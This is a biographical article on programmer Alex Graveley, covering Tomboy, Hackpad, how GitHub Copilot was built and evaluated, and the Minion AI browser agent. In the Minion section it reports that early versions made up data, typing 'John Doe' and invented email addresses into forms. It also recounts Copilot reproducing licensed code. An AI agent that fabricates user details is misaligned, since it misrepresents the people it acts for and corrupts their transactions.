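# Alex Graveley: from GNOME desktop software to GitHub Copilot and Minion AI

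## Early work: GNOME, Tomboy and Hackpad

Alex Graveley is a programmer and company founder who wrote the note-taking program Tomboy, co-founded the document service Hackpad, worked on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and then started Minion AI. Graveley worked on the GNOME desktop project from 1997 to 2007, and during those years also worked at the Linux company Ximian (November 2000 to May 2003), on Tomboy (from September 2004) and at VMware (December 2004 to June 2009). After VMware, Graveley worked at Hackpad (2011 to March 2014), Dropbox (to April 2015), the assistant service Magic (January 2016 to July 2017), hCaptcha (December 2017 to June 2018), MobileCoin (June 2018 to March 2019), GitHub (April 2020 to December 2022) and Minion AI (from March 2023).

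Those dates come from *Alex Graveley*, a profile on the cryptocurrency news site CryptoSlate. A line at the bottom assigns copyright in the text to Graveley, so readers should treat it as Graveley's own account. Old mailing lists and press reports confirm much of it, though they give better evidence for what Graveley made than for the job titles.

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. GNOME is a free desktop environment (windows, menus, basic applications) for Linux and similar systems. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text or code to predict what comes next, and can therefore generate it. An agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Graveley's work involved language models and agents mainly after 2020, following an earlier career mostly in desktop software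 and web documents.

### Ximian and the Soup library

Miguel de Icaza and Nat Friedman founded Ximian in October 1999. In *10 years of Ximian*, de Icaza describes the company as a group of friends, led by two founders with no business experience, who wanted to advance the Linux desktop. Its products included the mail program Evolution and the GNOME-based Ximian Desktop.

Graveley worked in Ximian Labs, a group that made tools for other programmers, where he built Soup, a tool for letting a program on one computer ask a program on another to do something and return the result. The established systems for this assumed a controlled office network, and firewalls often blocked them on the open internet. A newer standard, SOAP, got through firewalls by writing each request as structured text and sending it over the protocol that carries web pages. Graveley's *Making SOAP with Soup*, a paper for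 the 2001 Ottawa Linux Symposium, uses a weather query as its example. The client sends the method name (GetCurrentTemperature), the city (Boston) and the country, and the server returns the number 15 and the unit, Celsius.

Soup made this available to programs written in C. Its runtime queued requests and called the program back when an answer arrived, so a desktop application did not freeze while it waited. Soup also included a compiler, which read a formal description of a remote service and wrote the C code needed to call it. De Icaza (2001), in *Soup is checked into cvs*, introduced the code to GNOME's developers that May as the work of Graveley and Dick Porter, and in the symposium paper Graveley thanks Porter for extensive work on the compiler and runtime.

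The web-traffic part, libsoup, was the one that lasted. Graveley (2001), in *libsoup as a replacement for gnome-http*, offered it to the GNOME 2 developers in September as a general library for web requests and pointed out that it was logically separate from the SOAP code. According to the package description for *libsoup 2.26.3 i486 1gi*, the HTTP library began inside a SOAP implementation and later lost the SOAP part, some of which developers then rewrote.

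While Graveley was working on Soup, most of the Labs team moved to building Mono, Ximian's new open-source version of Microsoft's .NET programming framework. De Icaza (2003), in *Mailpost:earlystory*, recalls that only Graveley, on Soup, and Michael Meeks, on two GNOME components, stayed with their existing projects. Graveley therefore did not help start Mono, although Graveley's best-known program of the period would depend on it.

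Novell, a networking-software company, bought Ximian in the summer of 2003. Friedman (2003) announced the deal to the GNOME community on 4 August in *Novell acquires Ximian*. Graveley says the Ximian job ended in May, about three months earlier. If that date is right, Graveley never worked for Novell. The label "Ximian/Novell", which de Icaza was using by October 2003, describes the company after the sale and the developers around it. Graveley stayed active among those developers for years, but from outside the company.

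### Tomboy

The profile lists only continuing work on GNOME between May 2003 and September 2004, when Graveley began Tomboy. Sandy Armstrong (2009) provides good independent support for the September date. In *ANNOUNCE: Tomboy 1.0.0 Released*, written on 21 September 2009, Armstrong counted five years of work since Graveley checked in the first code. Armstrong, who was announcing releases by then, dedicated that version to Graveley for creating the program.

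Tomboy was a desktop note-taking program that sat in the corner of the screen. Users typed a heading and wrote a short note underneath, with simple formatting such as bold or strike-through. Many programs did this, but Tomboy also linked notes automatically. Whenever a note's heading appeared in the text of another note, Tomboy turned those words into a link. A user with a note called "Lisbon trip" could type those words in a monthly budget and click them to open the trip note. Tomboy worked much like a personal wiki, and Linux Magazine's *Projects on the Move* described each note as a wiki-style page.

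According to Tomboy's release notes (2008), version 0.3.0 introduced plugins, which let other programmers add features without changing the core program. Plugins provided printing, export to web pages and a connection to Evolution mail. Early versions also created links from words written in the run-together capitals of the first wikis, such as "ShoppingList", until version 0.3.1 switched this off by default.

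Graveley wrote Tomboy in C#, the language Microsoft designed for .NET, so on Linux it ran on Mono. This became an issue on 18 April 2006, when Graveley (2006), in *Tomboy in 2.16*, asked GNOME's developers whether they should "bite the bullet" and include Tomboy in the official desktop from GNOME 2.16. Graveley argued that many Linux distributions (packaged versions of Linux) already included it, that users need a reliable place for notes, and that other applications could build on Tomboy if they could count on it being there. Graveley also said that it still needed icons free of trademark trouble, support for icon themes, and basic documentation. GNOME already had a simpler sticky-notes program, and if Tomboy replaced it, users would need a way to transfer their notes.

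Mono was the harder issue. No GNOME application had required it before, so accepting Tomboy meant adding an entire runtime to the official desktop for a notes program. Graveley answered that many major distributions already shipped Mono, and that Tomboy was probably the smallest of the new Mono-based applications and the easiest to accept. Tomboy's small size did make it a gentle way to introduce Mono, but it also made the program a weak reason to take on such a large dependency.

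Federico Mena Quintero, writing from a Ximian address, replied within the hour. He supported the proposal but complained that Tomboy took 11 seconds from launch until it registered itself with the desktop, and he suggested measuring where the time went. Graveley (2006), in *Re: Tomboy in 2.16*, offered no diagnosis, replying in a single line that this was all the more reason to get more eyes on the code. Slow start-up was still being addressed three years later, when the notes for version 1.0.0 listed faster start-up and the closing of a bug titled "Tomboy is slow to start up".

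The other items moved faster. Graveley (2006) announced version 0.4.0 on 5 September in *ANNOUNCE: Tomboy 0.4.0 Released*. It used a new free icon set by default, allowed icon themes and included Armstrong's importer for old sticky notes. A version soon after removed an "old tintin image", which may explain the worry about trademarks. Tomboy became part of the GNOME 2 desktop.

Graveley's time in charge ended not long after that. The profile puts the end of the Tomboy work in 2006, and Graveley was still announcing releases in the second week of that September. By 29 October 2007 the announcements came from Boyd Timothy, who sent out version 0.9.0, and by 2009 they came from Armstrong. These dates matter for credit because some of the features that later users knew best arrived late. Chris Scobell contributed bulleted lists in version 0.5.2. Synchronising notes between computers came in 0.7.3,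 and notebooks for grouping them came in 0.9.3, after Timothy had taken over the announcements. The original program is most clearly Graveley's, including the small linked notes, the place in the panel and the plugin system. The release notes carry Graveley's copyright line through 2008, but that is weak evidence of continued work.

The argument over Mono outlasted Graveley's involvement. In April 2009 Hubert Figuière began Gnote, a translation of Tomboy from C# into C++ that did not need Mono. Willis (2009) reported in *New releases from Tomboy and Gnote* that this spare-time project quickly gained a following and revived the long-standing quarrel about Mono. Gnote's detractors prematurely declared victory when Figuière stopped maintaining it that October. Fedora, a large distribution, had chosen Gnote as its default notes program, and Fedora's packager Debarshi Ray took over the project.

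Willis stresses that Gnote was a roughly line-by-line port of Tomboy that used the same file format and could import a user's existing notes. Critics of Mono evidently valued Tomboy's design and wanted it without the runtime. Work on the original Tomboy stopped in 2017, and its developers rewrote it in Free Pascal as tomboy-ng. New versions of Gnote were still coming out in 2026.

### VMware and the Portland project

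For most of the Tomboy period Graveley had a full-time job at VMware, whose software lets one computer run several operating systems at once. The profile lists him as a Senior Member of Technical Staff from December 2004 to June 2009. He says there that he was technical lead on VMware Workstation 6.0 and created the Horizon Client for Linux, a program for using a desktop that runs on a company server. VMware released a free Linux program of this kind, View Open Client, on 3 February 2009 (eWeek, *VMware Launches First Free, Open-Source Virtual Desktop Client*, 2009). That date falls within Graveley's time at the company, and View Open Client is probably the same software under an earlier name.

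Tomboy seems to have been a side project during these years, since Graveley announced its releases from an address at beatniksoftware.com, which was also the program's home page, rather than from a VMware address.

Accounts from 2005 and 2006 also connect Graveley with Open Source Development Labs (OSDL), an organisation that promoted Linux, where he had a committee role rather than a job. In December 2005 OSDL brought together developers from more than two dozen desktop projects, and the main result was the Portland project. Linux had two main rival desktops, GNOME and KDE, and a company selling a Linux application had to consider which one its customers used. Portland was to supply a common set of interfaces so that an application could, for example, install itself properly on either. According to eWeek's *Linux Desktop Developers Find Common Ground* (2005), Graveley for GNOME and George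 Staikos for KDE agreed to lead a task force of four people, each choosing one further member. The task force was to decide which interfaces mattered most, ask software companies for their views and perhaps write a first draft.

It is unclear how much Graveley then did on Portland. Linux Magazine's article on Tomboy introduced Graveley as a recent member of the OSDL team. But when the editors of a GNOME journal wanted an interview about Portland in April 2006, Ramkrishna (2006), in *Re: Future Interviewees*, relayed that Graveley was not much involved and had suggested they ask Waldo Bastian, a KDE engineer. According to the same message, Graveley was working for VMware, which resolves the overlap with OSDL. Portland released a preview that month and version 1.0 in October 2006. Graveley helped to launch the project, but others probably contributed more to the finished work.

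### Hackpad and Dropbox Paper

Graveley left VMware in June 2009, and the next entry in the profile is Hackpad, in 2011. Like Tomboy, Hackpad was built around pages that link to one another as the user types, but it ran on the web and let many people write in the same page at once.

Igor Kofman and Graveley developed Hackpad, according to *Dropbox Paper*, a history of that product on the blog of the software company Nira. They based it on Etherpad, an open-source editor from 2008 in which several people can type into one document and see each other's changes as they happen. Each person's text can appear in its own colour. Every Etherpad document has its own web address, and anyone who has the address can join in.

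Hackpad kept the live editing and added ways to connect documents and people. Typing "@" could tag another user or create a new document, so scattered meeting notes could grow into a company wiki. Airbnb and Stripe, both young companies then, used Hackpad to build such wikis. Nira counts the "@" shortcut among the features that later became standard in this kind of software.

Kofman and Graveley forked Etherpad, meaning they copied its open-source code and developed the copy separately. They kept the result proprietary, which Nira reports upset some people in the open-source community. Etherpad's licence permits this, so the objection was about manners rather than law. Keeping the code closed was a departure for Graveley, whose Soup and Tomboy had both been open source. Hackpad's code became public in August 2015, under the same licence as Etherpad's and more than a year after Dropbox bought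 the company.

The start-up investor Y Combinator accepted Hackpad into its Winter 2012 batch. Y Combinator's directory entry, *HackPad*, describes "a realtime wiki for getting things done" and a team of two, but names only Kofman as a founder. It lists him under "Active Founders", which might explain why Graveley is missing. Nira's history supports Graveley's claim that he was a co-founder, or at least one of the two developers. The profile also says he was chief executive, but the only evidence for this is his own word, and Kofman was certainly the company's public face by the time of the sale.

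That sale became public on 17 April 2014, when The Next Web's *Dropbox acquires document collaboration service Hackpad* (2014) reported that Hackpad would join Dropbox and keep its service running. Dropbox, then known for storing and sharing files, had just bought the photo service Loom. eWeek's *Dropbox Adds Loom, Hackpad to Its Growing 'Family of Apps'* (2014) quoted Hackpad "founder Igor Kofman" as saying that Dropbox's resources and 270 million users would let the team reach many more people. According to Fenwick, the law firm that acted for Dropbox, the parties did not disclose the price. Graveley's profile dates the acquisition to March, which could also be correct if the deal closed before it was announced.

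Hackpad's successor, Dropbox Paper, went through several names. In April 2015 a Dropbox document editor called Composer came to light, and Fortune (2015) suggested that Hackpad might have been the basis for it. Dropbox also ran a private test of a product called Notes that year. On 15 October The Next Web's *Paper is Dropbox’s answer to Google Docs (sort of)* (2015) described Paper as a rebranded Notes. Dropbox fully launched Paper in January 2017. Dropbox (2017) reported that month that teams in the private test had created more than a million documents. It shut Hackpad down that July and moved its users to Paper.

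Paper's descent from Hackpad is well documented, including in Kofman's entry in the Y Combinator directory. Graveley's personal contribution is less clear. CryptoSlate's profile calls Graveley "the brains behind paper.dropbox.com", a claim that serves Graveley's own interests. By the profile's own dates, Graveley left Dropbox in April 2015, the month Composer surfaced, six months before the name Paper appeared and twenty-one months before the launch. Graveley could therefore have had at most a leading part in the early version, plus a half share in the Hackpad code and ideas it grew from.

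People at the time tended to credit Kofman. When Composer was discussed on Product Hunt, a site for new software, Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, congratulated "Igor and team". Graveley may still have contributed a lot, since outsiders usually credit whoever signs the announcements. But only Graveley himself seems to have said that he led Paper.

### hCaptcha and MobileCoin

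Graveley went from Dropbox to Magic, and then held two short jobs for which CryptoSlate's profile is the only source. From December 2017 Graveley was product lead at hCaptcha, building a test that distinguishes human visitors to a website from bots, and a marketplace for labelling images. From June 2018 to March 2019 Graveley was lead engineer at MobileCoin, designing a private digital currency for the messaging app Signal and a wallet service that relied on SGX, a protected area inside Intel processors. Graveley joined GitHub in April 2020.

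## GitHub Copilot: how it was built and who is credited

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside a programmer's editor. It uses the code around the cursor to suggest the rest of a line or a whole function. GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft bought in 2018, built Copilot on language models from OpenAI. It opened a technical preview, an early version for a limited group of outside users, on 29 June 2021 and released Copilot to everyone on 21 June 2022.

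Interviewers often introduce Graveley as Copilot's creator. Several people who were at GitHub at the time have described its origin, and they agree on the outline but disagree on some figures and on who deserves credit.

### A rough model and a very small team

Nat Friedman, the co-founder of Ximian, was GitHub's chief executive in 2020. He recalls on the Dwarkesh Podcast that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020, amazed him, and that he decided GitHub had to build products with it before he knew what they would be. OpenAI had already been trying GPT-3 and related models on code. Friedman brought in a couple of engineers, one of them Graveley, to make prototypes. The podcast's transcript names the other as "SkyUga", which is almost certainly a mishearing of "this guy Oege". Oege de Moor had joined GitHub when it bought his code-analysis company, Semmle, in 2019.

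Their first prototype was a chatbot for programming questions. Its demonstrations were impressive, but Friedman estimated that only about a quarter of its answers were good.

Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, interviewed Graveley in *Alex Graveley on Building Minion* (2024). He says he had followed AI for years and asked to join the project. According to him, nobody else wanted to, and many people thought Copilot was a waste of time. The common view was that AI applications worked badly, did too little, or had features nobody would pay for.

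Others remember similar doubts. In GitHub's own history of the project (GitHub, 2023), machine-learning engineer Albert Ziegler recalls that someone would ask about general code generation every six months or so, and the answer was always that the models could not do it. According to Syntax, a podcast for web developers, even the Copilot team doubted at first that the tool would be useful. Still, Graveley's statement that "no one else believed in AI" is an exaggeration, since the chief executive had started the project himself.

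In Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*, Dohmke, who worked at GitHub in 2020 and succeeded Friedman as chief executive, says the original team had about three people, and then five. He adds that this is "cheating a little bit", because much larger groups at OpenAI and Microsoft trained and ran the models.

Graveley says OpenAI first supplied a midsize model trained on whatever code it had, which it thought might be good for something. He corrects the interviewer, who assumes this was Codex, the better-known code model that OpenAI released in 2021. Ziegler says the first model handled only Python. A JavaScript model and a multi-language model came next, and the team was surprised that the multi-language model lacked some of the JavaScript model's problems.

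### Testing the model on other people's code

The team needed a way to tell whether a new model, or a new way of using it, was better than the last. Graveley calls the method "probably the craziest eval you can imagine", although it is easy to follow:

1. Download a random Python project from GitHub that comes with tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the project and checks the result.
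2. Run the tests and choose one that passes.
3. Delete the body of a function that the test checks, leaving the rest of the code in place.
4. Have the model write a new body.
5. Run the test again and record a pass or a fail.

Suppose a project contains a function called "median" and a test that checks that the median of 3, 1 and 2 is 2. The team would delete the function's body, keep its name and inputs, and have the model write a replacement. If the replacement returned 2, it passed, even if it looked nothing like the original. Nobody had to read the code to grade it, and GitHub had an almost endless supply of projects. A slide in *Lessons Learned From Building GitHub Copilot(s)* (Aftandilian, 2024) shows much the same loop for programmers who want to build their own AI tools.

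The method has two weaknesses. Wrong code can pass a carelessly written test. OpenAI also trained its code models on public GitHub projects, and the team drew its problems from the same pool, so the model may have passed some tests by reproducing the deleted code from its training data.

Graveley remembers a pass rate (the share of attempts that pass the test) of 6 to 8% at the start and 15% with the next version of the model. The rate then rose in small steps to between 60 and 70% by the time Copilot shipped about twelve months later, by which he must mean the 2021 preview. He gave these figures from memory in July 2024, so they are better evidence of the general rise than of any single number. He credits better models from OpenAI and better prompts (the text a model is given to continue). The team did no further training of the models itself in that period.

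With a 7% success rate, a single attempt is of little use. Graveley says the team would generate about ten answers and run the test on each to see which was right. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.93^10, or about 48%, which leaves about a 52% chance of at least one correct answer.

| Pass rate per attempt | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
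| 7% | 7% | 20% | 52% |
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 80% |
| 65% | 65% | 96% | nearly 100% |

The real gain was probably smaller, because a model's attempts at the same function are not independent. Some functions are easy for the model and others are too hard. If the 7% consisted entirely of functions that the model always got right, ten attempts would do no better than one.

Dohmke remembers much faster progress. He told Sequoia that by August 2020 the model solved 92% of a set of coding exercises submitted by GitHub's engineers, and 52% of the function bodies taken from open-source Python projects. The exercises were easier because they spelled out what the code had to do. Graveley says the rate passed 50% only late in the year before launch. One of them may have the dates wrong, or they may have counted differently. A model that passes 7% of single attempts could solve up to about 52% of functions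 with ten tries at each. Dohmke does not say how many tries the model had, and the match with his 52% figure could easily be chance.

GitHub's history describes some of the work on prompts, part of which probably came after the preview. Early versions sometimes suggested Python at the top of a new C# file. The team first added a line to the prompt naming the language, and about a month later found that including the file's path worked much better. A name like "connectiondatabase.py" indicated that the file was in Python and probably dealt with databases. Ziegler later built a component that searched the programmer's other open files for text similar to the code near the cursor and added what it found to the prompt. Johan Rosenkilde, a researcher on the team, calls this a huge boost to the share of suggestions that programmers accepted.

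### From a list of answers to ghost text

A test can identify the one good answer out of ten, but a programmer halfway through writing a function usually has no test for it yet and has to judge the answers. Graveley says the team tried an early interface that showed all the options and let the user pick. Friedman remembers that the team also wanted to use people's choices to improve the model.

Friedman says it was a bad experience. The user had to press a key, wait, and read three versions of the same block of code, and usually either none was good or the user could not tell which to choose. His complaint is consistent with a low pass rate. At 7%, a list of three contains nothing correct at least 80% of the time, and at 15%, about 60% of the time.

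The team then tried completing just a single line, using the drop-down menu where code editors already suggested names. That worked better, but the menu was poorly suited to showing a whole function.

Friedman attributes the next step in the design to Graveley. An editor can parse code into a syntax tree, an outline of which statements sit inside which functions and loops. Friedman recalls that Graveley's idea was to look up the cursor's place in this tree. If the cursor was at the start of a block, such as just after the first line of a new function, Copilot would suggest the whole block. Anywhere else, it would only finish the line. The user no longer had to ask for a long or short suggestion.

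Copilot then showed the result as ghost text, suggested code in grey at the cursor, which the programmer accepts with Tab or ignores by continuing to type. Gmail already completed sentences this way, and Friedman cites it as the inspiration but doesn't say who proposed copying it. According to Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, Microsoft's editor VS Code could not display ghost text when GitHub began work on Copilot, so its developers had to add it.

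Ghost text, which shows suggestions in grey, made errors easy to ignore. On stage at a conference, Dohmke called it "a way of getting around hallucinations", meaning the model's confident mistakes (Dohmke and Yan, 2024, *Copilots Everywhere*). People already knew that autocomplete guesses wrong, and they typed past it. Checking a bad grey suggestion took only a glance, much less effort than the key press, wait and reading required for a list.

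It also suited the way Graveley thinks people program. The team had tried having users first describe what they wanted and then generating the code. He concluded that people mostly do not plan ahead and are better at reacting to what is in front of them, and he says he can check a piece of code much faster than he can search for it. In *Lessons from Alex Graveley*, Buteau summarises Graveley's 2023 interview with the technology podcast No Priors and likewise says that a developer could quickly judge whether a suggested block did what they intended. This makes sense because a block usually does one thing. Someone who has just typed a function's name knows what the body should do and has only one suggestion to check against that.

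Copilot depended on speed. In Buteau's summary, a suggestion was useless once the developer had typed past the place where it belonged, and the team looked into network delays in different regions. A larger model would have been more accurate but slower. Friedman says Copilot came together only when the team used a model "small enough to be low latency, but big enough to be accurate".

Friedman says the whole search took four or five months. Hundreds of GitHub's own engineers then used the tool, and more than 60% of those who installed it were still using it after 30 days. Friedman considered that very high for such an intrusive tool. When the preview went out, the team told Dohmke that Copilot was writing about 25% of the code in files where it was switched on. He did not believe it and sent them back to check the data.

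### Who gets the credit

The CryptoSlate profile whose text belongs to Graveley lists him as principal engineer and chief architect of Copilot. No Priors' *What's Beyond GitHub Copilot?* uses the same two titles, and so do the notes to Sequoia's interview with Dohmke. The shared wording probably comes from Graveley's own professional profile, which No Priors links to. "Principal engineer" is an ordinary rank, and there is no reason to doubt it. "Chief architect" is plausible for someone who designed central parts of the product on a team of three to five, but neither Friedman nor Dohmke calls him that when telling the story, and Dohmke refers to him as "one of our other developers, Alex".

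"Creator" is a bigger claim, and Graveley is not the only person described that way. Chroma introduces him as "creator of GitHub Copilot", but Sequoia Capital credits de Moor with the idea of using GPT-3 for code and says that he "went on to create Copilot". Sequoia Capital also calls de Moor, who now runs the security company XBOW, Copilot's creator in the title of another episode. Podcast hosts wrote these introductions, which mostly show that both men are reputed to have created Copilot.

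GitHub itself credits a group. In his slides, Aftandilian says that GitHub Next, the company's research team, created the original Copilot with OpenAI. He worked in that team, so he was crediting his own colleagues, and his statement doesn't specify who did what. Dohmke recalls that de Moor led the team at the time. GitHub's 2023 history quotes Ziegler, Rosenkilde and two other researchers and never mentions Graveley. However, it relied on interviews and appeared five months after he left, so his absence is weak evidence about his role.

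The strongest evidence of Graveley's role is for specific contributions. Friedman credits him with the rule for choosing between a line and a block of code. Friedman qualifies this with "I think", and he had known Graveley since Ximian. But he ran GitHub, followed the prototypes closely and had no obvious reason to give away credit for the idea. Dohmke says that Graveley came up with the name. Graveley expected "Copilot" to appeal to Friedman, who flies planes as a hobby.

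De Moor's strongest claim to credit is for the first demonstration. Dohmke describes a video call in June 2020 in which de Moor typed requests into the model while colleagues watched it produce working syntax. Ziegler's credit for the component that uses neighbouring files is equally well supported, by a colleague's fairly detailed account. OpenAI made the models, and without them the pass rate would have stayed near 7% however good the interface was.

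It is therefore fair to call Graveley one of Copilot's creators, with a large share in how it behaves in the editor. Calling him the sole creator takes credit from others, especially de Moor.

### The dispute over copied code

Graveley also defended Copilot in public. In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer science professor at Texas A&M University, complained on Twitter that Copilot produced large chunks of his copyrighted code without his name or licence. According to DevClass, a news site for programmers, Davis had typed a comment asking for a "sparse matrix transpose", a standard operation on large tables of numbers that are mostly zeros, and Copilot's first suggestion closely matched code he had published. Another developer got similar results. Davis had released the code under the LGPL, an open-source licence that lets others reuse code on certain conditions.

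Graveley replied that the code was "Similar, but different", that the problem was hard, and that he would welcome solutions that worked at scale. This was a weak answer to Davis, because copyright can cover close adaptations as well as exact copies. DevClass also found that the suggestion matched Davis's explanatory comments. Programmers who arrive at the same calculation, as they may well do, are unlikely to describe it in the same words.

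Copilot had a filter for this, which compared each suggestion, with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against public code on GitHub and hid any match or near match. Davis said that he had it switched on and got the same result. GitHub estimated that about 1% of suggestions might contain a passage longer than roughly 150 characters from the training data. At that rate, a programmer who sees a hundred suggestions in a day would see one such suggestion a day on average.

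Within weeks, on 3 November, Butterick (2022) announced in *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot* that he and other lawyers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in San Francisco on behalf of possibly millions of GitHub users. After two rounds of dismissals and amendments, three claims remained. Two were for breach of contract. The third relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that, among other things, forbids removing "copyright management information" such as an author's name or a copyright notice.

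The trial judge dismissed the DMCA claim, and on 27 September 2024 allowed the programmers to appeal the dismissal before the rest of the case ended (Venable, *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). They lost the appeal on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), Judge Eric Miller wrote for the appeals court that the programmers were entitled to sue because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of harm. But the court rejected their claim because the law forbids removing copyright information from a copy of an existing work, and by the programmers' own account Copilot writes new works that never contained it. The court refused to consider a second theory, about the code that went into the models, because the programmers had forfeited it.

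In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief urging this result. The ruling is narrower than the headline might suggest, because the court did not decide that Copilot may reproduce licensed code, and the two contract claims were not part of the appeal. Those claims are closer to Davis's complaint, which was that people who reuse open-source code should follow its licence.

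Graveley was not a defendant. He left GitHub in December 2022, six months after Copilot's general release and a month after the lawsuit began. He told Chroma that he left to return to an old idea, a computer that could carry out a personal assistant's tasks, because the models were finally good enough. That project became Minion AI.

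## Minion AI and Comet: agents that use a web browser

Graveley first tried to automate a personal assistant's work in 2016. According to the dates in CryptoSlate's profile, he was then an engineer at Magic, where he built a system that generated text responses. In the Chroma interview, he describes a similar system from the same year, almost certainly the same one, but doesn't name the company.

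Human assistants chatted with customers, then used the web to do what the customers wanted, such as buying things, paying bills or managing a calendar. Graveley's system suggested the next reply based on the chat, and the assistant could edit it before sending. The system used a sequence-to-sequence model, an earlier kind of language model that turns one piece of text into another, as in translation. Inexperienced assistants also learned from the suggestions how to stay polite with a rude customer or promise an answer within the hour.

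The assistant still had to do the errand. Paying a bill meant opening a website, finding the right page and filling in a form, but the model could only write text for a chat. Graveley says he could not figure out how to make it interact with the real world. Context windows (the most text a model can take in at once) were also far too small then for a web page. He thought he needed a mathematics PhD to get any further, so he gave up shortly before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. He now considers that a mistake. But he had learned what people ask assistants to do and where the tasks get complicated, and he came back to the problem after Copilot.

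### How Minion booked a hotel

Minion was a browser agent, a system in which a language model uses ordinary web pages by reading, clicking and typing. The user typed a request into a chat. Minion's software then gave the model a snapshot of the current page and the chat, and the model chose one action, such as clicking something, filling in a field or writing to the user. The software carried out the action and took a new snapshot.

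Graveley's usual example is a hotel booking, which goes roughly like this:

1. The user asks for a hotel. The start page has a link for booking hotels, so the model clicks it.
2. Expedia opens. The page has fields for a place and dates, but the chat contains neither, so the model asks the user where and when.
3. Minion stops until the user answers.
4. With the answer now in the chat, the model fills in the fields, runs the search and presents some hotels. Minion stops again.
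5. The user picks one. The model works through the booking, checks the details and asks the user to pay.

Minion kept acting until it sent the user a question or a message, then stopped. It had no "finished" state. After a booking, it would report success and ask whether the user needed anything else, and a user who didn't could leave. Graveley liked this rule because software has difficulty telling whether a web task has succeeded. The user could judge that during the session, and the team could study successes and failures afterwards.

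The rule also required a person to approve each payment. It gave much less protection against mistakes during the task, since a wrong click between two messages took effect without approval.

Long conversations were a problem because everything from earlier tasks stayed in the model's input. If the user booked a hotel and then wanted a flight, the dates and the city still mattered, but most of the rest of the hotel conversation was a distraction. The team tried making training examples by joining two unrelated tasks at random. Graveley also wanted people to carry out real combined tasks, so that the model could learn which details to carry over.

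Minion kept very little information about its users beyond details such as a name and an email address. Graveley said in July 2024 that he did not yet know how to handle preferences. A simple "favourite airline" entry does not work for someone who likes Southwest for some parts of the United States and another airline for flights overseas.

### Fitting a web page into the model

The model needed the page's contents to choose an action, and Graveley says a page on a site like Amazon is half a megabyte. Models process text as tokens, which are often short pieces of words. At a rough four characters per token, half a megabyte is about 125,000 tokens, and the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 could take in about 4,000.

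At first, the team discarded everything on the page except the buttons and fields and had the model pick the best one. Even that list was often too long, so the software gave the model ten or twenty options at a time and narrowed the choice over several calls. A page with 200 buttons and fields, split into groups of 20, would need ten calls to find the best in each group and an eleventh to choose among those.

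This worked badly because a button marked "Continue" means one thing under a hotel form and another under a newsletter sign-up, and the list left out the surrounding content that distinguishes them. Chroma's interviewer pointed out that a model's choices may also be inconsistent. It may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, in which case the winner depends on how the software happened to group the options.

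OpenAI then released models with longer context windows. The team compressed the DOM, the browser's structured outline of a page, until the whole page fitted. The model could now see every button in its place on the page and choose only once, and Graveley says the results were a lot better. The team also learned from the long-context models which parts of a large page mattered. Over time, the team collected enough data to select those parts automatically and send only them to the model that chose the action.

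In July 2024 Graveley therefore said that context length no longer mattered much to Minion. He compared the long-context stage to the scaffolding that holds up an arch until the keystone is in. But the later design depends heavily on the selection, because the model cannot choose a field that the task needs if the selection has dropped it.

### "John Doe" and the training data

Early versions of Minion made things up. When a form required a name and the user had not given one, the model typed "John Doe". It also invented email addresses.

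The team first fixed this by adding a line to the prompt that listed the user's name as "undefined", which led the model to ask for it. Graveley calls this a hack, but it produced examples of the right behaviour that the team could use for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on chosen examples). Manual corrections supplied more examples. In some, the chat contained the name and the model filled it in, and in others the name was missing and the model asked for it. The training data needed both kinds, because a model trained only on the second might learn to ask for the name even when the user had just given it. The team also checked whether the model had filled a field with a value that it could not have derived from the context.

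Addresses and phone numbers needed similar examples. Graveley says that at some point the model learned to ask for missing information in general. Chroma's interviewer found it odd that a model needs examples of not knowing something, since people apparently don't. Graveley was not sure that people can do without them.

Human labellers produced the examples, and their method changed as the model improved. At first the model proposed actions until the labeller approved one. Later the labeller could reject an action and say what to do instead. Eventually the labeller did the task, and the model wrote the reasoning for each step afterwards. This is much faster, but the model's reasons, though plausible, may differ from the labeller's own.

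To generate the reasoning, the team had a model answer a long list of questions about each situation, such as whether this was the right page, whether it had enough information, and what the next logical step was. The team then trained Minion's model on the relevant answers so that it could produce a short version of the same reasoning while a user waited.

Minion also practised with a simulated user. The team first wrote a full description of each task for a labeller to follow, but found that these descriptions were unlike real requests because people rarely plan ahead, as Graveley had already seen with Copilot. The team then gave the description to a second model and told it to answer questions only as they came up, as a person would. Graveley thought these simulated users were still too sensible, since models learn from published text, which mostly makes sense. He wanted a user who changed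 their mind all the time.

The team had checkers for single steps and for whole tasks, including some for invented information and some for bad reasoning. Whole tasks needed their own check because a series of reasonable clicks can still end in the wrong booking. In July 2024, Graveley guessed that the team had about 140,000 samples and used about 30,000 of them. He didn't say whether a sample was one step or a whole task, so the 30,000 may cover far fewer tasks.

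The company did most of its training with LoRA, which leaves the original model as it is and stores a small set of changes to it. Graveley compares these changes to a "diff", the list of edits that programmers share instead of whole files. He says LoRA gave worse results than full fine-tuning, but the small company used it because it saved time and money, particularly when the necessary chips were scarce.

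He gave Chroma no success rate for Minion, so it is hard to say how well all this worked.

### Why long tasks fail

Graveley insisted on keeping the system simple because errors compound. If each call to a model is right "maybe 90% of the time", he says, a long chain of calls ends in "slop".

If every step of a task must succeed, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing is the success rate of one step raised to the power of the number of steps. At 90% per step, a five-step task succeeds 59% of the time (0.9^5), and a ten-step task succeeds 35% of the time.

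| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

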